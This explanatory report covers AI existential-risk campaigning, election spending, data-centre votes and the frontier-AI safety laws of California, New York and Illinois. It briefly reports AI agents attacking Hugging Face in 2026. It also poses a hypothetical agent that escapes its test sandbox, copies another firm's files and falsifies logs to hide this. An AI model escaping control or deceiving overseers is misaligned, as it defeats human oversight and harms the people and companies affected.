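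Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. But the attendees had chosen to come to a talk about human extinction, and 93% agreed beforehand that preventing it should be a global priority. The survey had no comparison group, and some respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The event is decent evidence that a long argument can increase worry among interested newcomers, but not that it leads them to act, because the survey did not ask about action.

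### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics think the warnings do damage even when they persuade people, because they draw attention away from harm AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords similarly did not want apocalyptic fears, which it considered exaggerated, to distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation, although it did not rule out a catastrophe.

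According to Bareis and colleagues, critics believe the debate takes up research effort, regulators' attention and money. The critics would rather use these to address the power of large technology companies, society's dependence on private infrastructure and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. The review of 81 papers gives the critics some support, because it found little backing for many claims about existential risk and little discussion of politics or infrastructure. But Bareis and colleagues did not measure whether the debate had shifted anyone's attention, and reading papers about extinction can't show what their authors, or the officials who read them, would otherwise have worked on.

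Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection that warnings of existential risk distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

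The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 in the first experiment and did not clearly change in the third. If the distraction objection were right, those ratings should have fallen. People also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

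The second experiment found some evidence of distraction, as the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. Together, the experiments are good evidence against a large, consistent effect on individual concern, though a small effect remains possible.

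*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The University of Zurich, where Hoes and Gilardi work, quotes Hoes making the more careful claim that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. Reading a few headlines in a study is also different from being exposed to years of news coverage.

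More importantly, the objection is partly about institutions, and a survey of individuals cannot settle that part. A person can worry about extinction and bias at once, but if a parliamentary committee has ten hearing days and uses four on extinction, it has only six left for everything else. A foundation's grants and a regulator's few technical experts are limited in the same way. However, a warning might persuade the committee to add four hearing days, and then other subjects would lose nothing. Finding out which happened would require records of grants, staff and hearings from before and after the warnings of 2023, and some estimate of what would have happened without them.

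### Whether the summer of 2026 changed the answer

All of these experiments took place before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Loss of control now has several precedents, whereas it had no obvious one when Trippenbach and colleagues tested their messages. According to their theory, this should make messages about it more persuasive, because people judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example. But the best-known victims were companies and government websites, which most people will find harder to relate to than a lost job or a child's death. The incidents also don't help people grasp exponential growth. Messages about losing control have probably become more persuasive, but are much less likely to have overtaken messages about jobs or children.

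Polls do not show a surge in general concern. In May, before the incidents, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. In September, the figure in an AP-NORC poll was 64%. The pollsters asked somewhat different questions, so the apparent fall means little, though a large rise would probably have been visible. People's reasons could still have changed while the total stayed about the same. The Associated Press also reports that Americans overwhelmingly want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, a concern closer to the warnings than the speed of development is. Testing the same 18 messages on a new American sample would show whether extinction has moved up the ranking, and asking participants to sign a real petition at the end would show whether anyone acts on the warning.

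## Advocacy groups, campaign money and elections

Campaigners who want governments to act on existential risk have lobbied individual legislators, organised protests and built coalitions with groups that have other complaints about AI. In 2026 two rival networks funded by AI money, one of which supported stricter rules, spent more than $110 million on the US midterm elections. Voters turned against the AI industry in November, though mainly because of data centres near their homes.

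### Lobbying and protest

ControlAI, a London campaign group, lobbies British MPs and members of the House of Lords. Its staff brief them on the risk from superintelligence and ask them to sign a public statement in favour of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. Politicians from several parties have signed. Signing is easy for politicians because it doesn't commit them to a vote, and the British bill that might have contained such rules has stalled. ControlAI has helped to draw political attention to the risk, but its lobbying has not yet led to a legal duty.

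PauseAI, a largely volunteer movement that wants a halt to frontier AI development, lobbies and protests. After one weekend event, several participants met their own members of the European Parliament, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. In February 2026 the British branch helped to organise a march past OpenAI's offices in London. About 300 people took part, and PauseAI UK describes it as the largest protest ever focused exclusively on AI risks. The march was a coalition effort, since another organiser, Pull the Plug, concentrates on harms that AI already causes.

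PauseAI does not allow civil resistance. Two activists who met through it wanted to use such methods and started a separate group, Stop AI, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

Waging Nonviolence (2025) argued that AI risk had no mass movement because the danger felt too abstract and no trigger event comparable to the Chernobyl disaster had amplified the message of existing campaigners. The agent incidents of summer 2026 were the nearest thing yet to a trigger. Irreplaceable, an American group that veterans of climate campaigns helped to start, launched on 28 August, about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The group must have begun preparing earlier, so the attack probably enlarged its audience rather than prompting its founding.

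The group Irreplaceable demands "a say, a stake, a slowdown". The slowdown would prevent the development of AI systems that pose existential risks. The other two demands concern who decides how people use AI and who profits from it. The group called a national walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including the union National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the consumer group Public Citizen.

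Reports of the walkout are clearer about its geographic spread than its turnout. Organisers had planned for more than 100 colleges. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* gives the expected number of locations as more than 50, and TGcom24's *Prima "compagno di studi", oggi nemico* reports thousands of students in 31 states. Even the lowest plausible turnout is far above the 300 people PauseAI gathered in London.

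Many of those students had come about other issues. At Florida A&M they talked about surveillance. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reports that organisers in Colorado stressed the climate, jobs for graduates and a statewide moratorium. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reports that the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association wanted "schools, not screens", although an organiser there did call for stronger safety measures. This is roughly what the message experiments would predict. People can support a freeze for almost any reason, which helps to draw a crowd but makes it harder to tell a politician what the crowd wants.

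### The nuclear freeze comparison

Irreplaceable tells its supporters that a million people filled Central Park in 1982 and that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". The movement behind that demonstration began in 1980, when Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the vehicles that deliver them. Earlier campaigns had opposed single weapons or asked one side to act alone, and Forsberg thought a simple demand on both superpowers would be far more popular.

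She was right about its popularity. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* recounts that activists put the idea on the ballot in three state Senate districts in Massachusetts, where 59% of voters approved it even though Ronald Reagan carried the same districts. Later propositions, which covered about a third of the American electorate, passed almost everywhere. Polls found at least 70% support for a bilateral freeze, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a symbolic resolution 278 to 149. Every major Democratic candidate for president then endorsed the freeze. The issue had become partisan by 1984, when Reagan, who had not endorsed it, won 49 states.

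No nuclear freeze ever took effect, but The Nation, in a piece adapted from a book on how to stop the AI industry, argues that the movement succeeded by pushing Reagan towards arms control. In April 1982, as support for the campaign surged, he declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". At Reykjavík in 1986, he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. Both countries later cut their arsenals by more than 80%, much further than a freeze would have gone. The historian Henry Maar credits both public pressure and the two leaders.

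The best evidence for this account is a private remark by Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, who wrote that "the fact that the activists have our attention should be kept secret". Officials had no reason to flatter the movement in private. But the remark doesn't show that the movement changed policy, and there may have been other influences. Reagan wrote in his diary that the film *The Day After* had left him "greatly depressed", and Gorbachev, who came to power after the movement had peaked, had his own economic reasons to disarm. The film also seems to have moved the public. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who named nuclear war as the most important problem nearly quadrupled between July and December 1983, to 24%. The later survey began days after the broadcast. A freeze activist had run the film's publicity, so the movement also deserves some of the credit for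 the shift in public opinion.

Conservatives remember the nuclear freeze campaign differently. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, published in National Review, Rothman (2026) calls the people who want to freeze AI the technology's "most dogmatic opponents", and the magazine revives the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the nuclear freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". The usual argument for that verdict is that a freeze in 1982 would have left Soviet medium-range missiles pointing at Western Europe and stopped the United States from deploying its own in reply. The American missiles arrived in 1983, and on this view Reagan's refusal to freeze led to the 1987 treaty that eliminated both sets.

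That is a serious objection to the nuclear freeze, but it applies only partly to AI. A freeze in 1982 would have kept the United States at a disadvantage in one class of weapon, whereas a mutual pause in AI would preserve any lead American companies have. The objection would apply fully if the United States paused alone.

Other differences from the campaign against nuclear weapons make the AI campaign's task harder. The Nation accepts that nobody could deny the danger of nuclear weapons, and that people had been organising against them for years. Two governments owned nearly all the warheads, whereas private companies in several countries build AI and sell it to people who find it useful. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a banned training run looks much like any other work in a data centre.

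Irreplaceable's strategy also leaves out what Forsberg valued most about her own demand, that it bound both sides. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out steps towards American federal law. The group wants to build its base in 2026, agree on a shared agenda with other organisations in 2027, press candidates in the 2028 elections and win binding rules by 1 January 2030. A movement may well need that long, but the timetable is slow for a campaign whose slogan calls for action now, particularly if the researchers it quotes are right that AI could kill everyone within a decade.

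### A coalition from Steve Bannon to the teachers' union

The Pro-Human AI Declaration, announced on 4 March 2026, took coalition-building further. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, helped coordinate it. Dawn lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the signatories, along with Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Yoshua Bengio.

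They agreed on 34 principles under five themes, such as keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrations of power. The specific measures include a ban on legal personhood for AI, compulsory labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. A union or a church could support all three without believing that AI might cause extinction.

The declaration's clearest result so far is its list of signatories, which matters because unions and churches have members, staff and local branches that can contact legislators. Most of the celebrities who signed the institute's superintelligence statement lack these. But the declaration has 34 principles, whereas the nuclear freeze campaign had a single demand, so a politician can easily endorse the declaration in general and vote against any one part of it.

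The institute also paid for an $8 million advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes two of the advertisements. One is about whether children will still grow up with human friends, teachers and first dates, and the other, addressed to workers, includes the line "our hands built America". Neither description mentions extinction. The institute exists largely because of extreme risks, but it chose to campaign on children and work. Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, endorsed the campaign.

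### The charge of astroturfing

Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the Future of Life Institute of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China. Irreplaceable faces accusations of astroturfing, or presenting a professionally funded campaign as spontaneous. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that the group offered organisers $2,000 a week to coordinate about a dozen campuses each. One of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also works for the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. The founder of an AI safety fellowship said Irreplaceable originated at the Center. The Center has received money from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as one of the main dangers to humanity.

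Irreplaceable calls itself "a people-powered movement" of "everyday Americans" and asks the public for donations, but its public pages do not name its donors. Paid organisers prove little, since unions and climate groups employ them too, and several of the walkout's partners have large memberships of their own. The missing donor names are a better reason for suspicion, because a student who walks out over surveillance might reasonably want to know if most of the money comes from people who mainly fear extinction.

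### Two networks of AI money

Much larger sums went into elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. One super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants one light set of national rules instead of separate state laws. By June 2026 it had received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $100 million with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that holds a large stake in OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

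Two former members of Congress founded Public First Action in late 2025 to oppose it. The non-profit supports super PACs that back candidates of either party who want stricter rules. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, and Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, quotes the company's complaint that "vast resources" had gone to the other side. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July but said this money could not be used to influence any candidate's election, according to CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own to an allied super PAC.

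By the time Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Some of its other donors are anonymous, and Leading the Future has a non-profit arm that can keep its donors secret too.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's final spending at more than $63 million, by the group's own figures, and Leading the Future's at at least $54 million. The side that wanted regulation therefore probably spent more, even though Leading the Future had announced commitments of $140 million. Both groups spent much less than Elon Musk, who spent over $445 million on the election, and the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent $166 million.

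Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won and two were in races still undecided at the time of the count, compared with 10 winners among Public First's 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, and backing such candidates can raise a committee's win rate without changing any results. The races that the groups seriously contested are more informative. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) and *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) give further figures for those races.

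| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, House, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8 million against Alex Bores. Public First: $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a linked super PAC: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Florida, governor | Leading the Future: over $2 million for Byron Donalds | Donalds won, but supports state AI rules |
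| North Carolina, House, Democratic primary | Public First: over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| California, House | Public First: $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener | Wiener won |

Bores wrote New York's law on frontier AI, and his defeat in June became the standard example of the industry's power. But Public First spent almost twice as much to help him as the industry spent against him, so money alone can't explain why he lost. The victory also cost Leading the Future donations. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees revolted, and in October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate again.

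Both networks spent most of their money in primaries, where fewer people vote and an unknown candidate gains more from advertising. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that by late October the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. The Intercept attributes the industry's retreat to polls on data centres and AI.

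Hardly any of this money paid for arguments about extinction. Leading the Future planned advertisements about economic opportunity and immigration that need not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Public First Action's early advertisements praised one Republican senator for her work on children's online safety and another for supporting limits on chip exports to China. The results are therefore weak evidence of how voters would respond to a candidate who campaigned on existential risk.

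Smaller groups made more direct threats. Guardrails Action told politicians in October to commit to safety rules or face "active, mobilized opposition" (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against a Democratic congressman in California and a Republican candidate in Montana, and both lost.

Industry donors can also benefit from politicians who do not share their views. A bill needs a majority in the House, normally 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so stopping a law is much easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed to the 60-vote rule after the election. A few friendly senators might be enough to block the AI bills that Democrats have promised for 2027.

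### The November midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. They also gained six governorships. In an NBC exit poll cited in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, and two-thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good.

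The question behind the 56% figure combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about a local building site counted the same as one who feared extinction. Respondents could also name as many major factors as they liked. HR NEWS reports that when pollsters asked voters to rank issues before the election, AI did not come near the top. Both findings can be true, since a voter might call the cost of living, the war in Iran and AI all major factors while caring most about prices.

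The Democrats' victory also has ordinary explanations. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were furious about the cost of living and the war, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Opposition to data centres may also have contributed. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of local data centres favoured the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. The association held after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But a survey at one point in time cannot show whether people chose Democrats because of data centres or adopted the position of a party they already preferred.

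Some candidates thought campaigning against data centers would help them. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

### How many data-centre measures passed

Reports give different totals for the local votes on data centres. The best figure for 3 November is 41 measures in ten states. Voters favoured new limits in 40 of them. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, which includes every result, and Talking Points Memo both give this count.

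Most of the other totals cover a different period or come from before the counting ended. Engadget's total of 45 measures dates from the morning after the vote, when five places had not reported any results. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites Ballotpedia's total of at least 50 for all of 2026, and 46 of the 47 decided measures went in favour of limits. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports 47, with two results outstanding. The totals also depend on what counts as one measure. Wilmington, Ohio, held four zoning votes on the same day, so counting each vote gives a total three higher than counting the town once. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) also includes votes on recalling officials who had supported data centres.

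By every count, the industry won only once, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand residents. Voters there rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

The measures were often modest, despite passing by wide margins. A common type limits a site's electricity demand, typically to 25 megawatts, and Trenton in Ohio passed such a limit with 80% of the vote. One measure in Maine stops new projects for 180 days, and others are outright bans. These rules are binding, unlike nearly everything else that campaigners won in 2026. But state law often protects projects that are already approved, and a developer can look for land in another town. National Law Review expects owners of existing data centres to benefit, because they will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

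### Bills, land or extinction

The limits address worries about the power grid and neighbourhoods much better than worries about what an AI model can do. A 25-megawatt limit applies equally to a data centre that trains a frontier model and one that streams films. Ohio residents told WVXU about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. A Florida organiser told Mother Jones that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026).

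In the August survey, people explained their opposition to data centres in their own words. The most common reason was environmental damage (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), distrust of AI and its industry (13%) and utility costs (10%). The figure for costs is oddly low given what organisers heard, though people who mentioned energy or water may have been thinking about prices. Any fear of extinction would fall within the 13%, and the one respondent from that group whom Talking Points Memo quotes wants AI to be "proven safe" before companies deploy it on a massive scale. That is closer to the warnings of existential risk than a complaint about noise is, but it does not necessarily mean the respondent fears extinction.

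Existential risk therefore probably influenced only a small share of the vote, though some winners did raise the subject. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their AI risks human extinction. According to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing in December to make existential risk the next political fight over AI in the run-up to 2028, after a campaign in which data centres had been the main theme.

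Michigan came closest to testing the stricter proposals at the ballot box. Its new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and William Lawrence, who won a House seat there, called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Lawrence built his campaign around opposition to local data centres, and El-Sayed was outspoken about them too, so it is unclear from their victories whether supporting a ban or a pause won them any votes.

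## Frontier AI laws in the American states

Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, whose races drew heavy spending from the AI networks, had each written a state law on frontier AI. California adopted Wiener's in September 2025, New York adopted Bores's that December, and Illinois adopted its own in July 2026. The three laws require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and to report certain incidents to the state. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The three laws omit most of that bill's stricter requirements.

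### SB 1047

Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in 2024 with the backing of the advocacy groups Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The center, a non-profit, had published the one-sentence statement on extinction a year earlier, so the link between the warnings and the bill is unusually direct. After the veto, the groups issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), which credited the bill with bringing AI safety to the front of a national movement.

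The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million, as well as expensive fine-tuned versions. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, it would have placed duties on the companies that rent out computing power as well as on developers. Its main requirements were these:

- Developers would have had to be able to shut down a model completely, together with its copies and modified versions.
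- An independent auditor would have checked each developer's safety practices every year.
- Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Operators of computing clusters would have had to know which customers were training large models on their machines.
- A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the field.

Gluck (2024) writes in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that the bill would also have imposed a form of liability on developers to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction. Experts told CSIS that even committed supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. European legislators never considered a compulsory shutdown power for their own AI Act.

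The bill passed the legislature in August 2024. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes the lobbying campaign that preceded the vote as intense. OpenAI opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them science fiction, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Other opponents accepted that there might be a danger but wanted Congress to deal with it, or feared that the bill would slow AI development in California, which led the industry.

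Developers of open models had a more specific objection. They publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and change it. They cannot switch off copies on other people's computers or foresee everything those copies will be trained to do. Late amendments resolved the first problem by limiting the shutdown duty to models under the developer's own control. Liability for other people's modifications was harder to address, because it gives developers a strong reason not to publish weights at all. Supporters of the bill could accept that result for the most dangerous models, since nobody can recall weights after publication. People who valued open models for research and competition would be giving up a lot to prevent a harm that had not yet happened.

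### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He argued that a rule based on cost and computation would give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and would have applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

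Although the governor vetoed Wiener's bill, he agreed with him that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he rejected the view that the state had no role in the matter. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's objection to compute thresholds is reasonable, but it does not fit well with the law he signed a year later. That law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, which leaves small, specialised models even further outside its scope. In his veto message, Newsom also never mentioned the shutdown duty or the audits, the two provisions that the later law left out. He probably cared more about how heavy the duties were than about how the law selected models, since a crude threshold does less damage when the companies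 it covers only have to publish documents.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener wrote those recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, according to a California Legislature analysis. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

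SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown duty, Board of Frontier Models and rules for computing clusters, and it extended the deadline for reporting an incident from 72 hours to 15 days. According to CSIS, the first version of SB 53 did not require outside evaluation. That requirement was added in July 2025 and removed from the final text. Developers now have to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, and a developer that involved none can comply by saying so.

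The liability provision shrank too. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets penalties of up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, or violating the company's own safety framework. The bill sets no penalty for causing a catastrophe, but it leaves developers' liability under other laws unchanged. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that can face these penalties.

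A few changes went the other way. In July 2025 SB 53 defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 100 people or do $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. By September the threshold had fallen to 50 people, and the final text counts serious injuries as well as deaths. SB 53 was also the first of these bills to name loss of control among its risks, as CSIS points out. SB 1047 had concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and other critical harms. Although the duties attached to loss of control became lighter, developers must now explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. Hardly anyone outside the debate on existential risk was raising that worry when the campaign for these bills began.

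### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California finished its own law. The original bill required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it applied to models that had cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS links this provision to the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost very little.

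Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that the legislature rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 repealed the original text and replaced it with one that Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as closely tracking California's law. They removed the audits, the whistleblower rules and the provision on distilled models.

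New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also created an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, and gave the department power to write detailed rules. To operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the developer does not have to show that its model is safe, as it might to get a licence.

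Illinois went further than any other state when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face days later, so that attack cannot have prompted the law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee must not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything it reasonably needs, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

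The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own framework, but does not have to judge whether that framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe. A developer that promises little could therefore pass easily. Industry helped shape the provision. The local station Rewind 93.5 reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others.

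Two other California bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, deal with who may do such checking. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to complain about them. The original SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits. Neither original bill required frontier developers to hire an auditor, so Illinois's rule goes further in that respect.

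The following table compares the three state laws. The Illinois column follows the engrossed bill, the version that left the state Senate.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from control | Same | Same |
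| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Audits | Voluntary | Voluntary | Every year, by an independent auditor |
| Shutdown duty | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
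| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must also report incidents, but the penalties in all three laws apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, a gap in enforcement that the table does not show.

Lawyers disagree about how much the remaining differences matter. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says that together they set a national standard in practice, because frontier developers offer the same models everywhere. The second view seems more accurate, since the laws' definitions are almost identical word for word and a developer that meets the strictest deadline meets the others too.

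### An escaped agent in three states

Suppose a developer with revenue of $800 million finds at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that an agent has escaped its test environment. The agent reached the internet and copied another company's files, causing $2 million in damage but no injuries.

If a model's escape costs $2 million but injures nobody, the developer probably doesn't have to file an incident report in any of the three states. All three require reports only of a "critical safety incident", which they define in the same four ways. Three of these are unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The escape fits none of those three.

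The fourth definition covers a model that deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. Suppose the agent had also falsified its activity logs to hide its escape. The developer would then have to answer two more questions. One is whether the deception took place during an evaluation designed to elicit it, in which case it does not count. The other is whether it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the developer concludes that the incident qualifies, its deadlines are as follows:

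- In California it must report to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March, 15 days after discovery.
- In New York it must report to the new office within the Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March.
- In Illinois it must report by the same hour to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

CSIS gives Illinois's deadline for reporting a critical incident as 15 days, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets it at 72 hours. New York and Illinois count from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has occurred, whereas California counts from when the developer discovers it. A company that had good grounds for suspicion on 1 March but took until 10 March to confirm the facts could argue that its 15-day deadline in California was 25 March.

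If the agent had instead got into a hospital's systems and put patients in imminent danger, the developer would have 24 hours in every state to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

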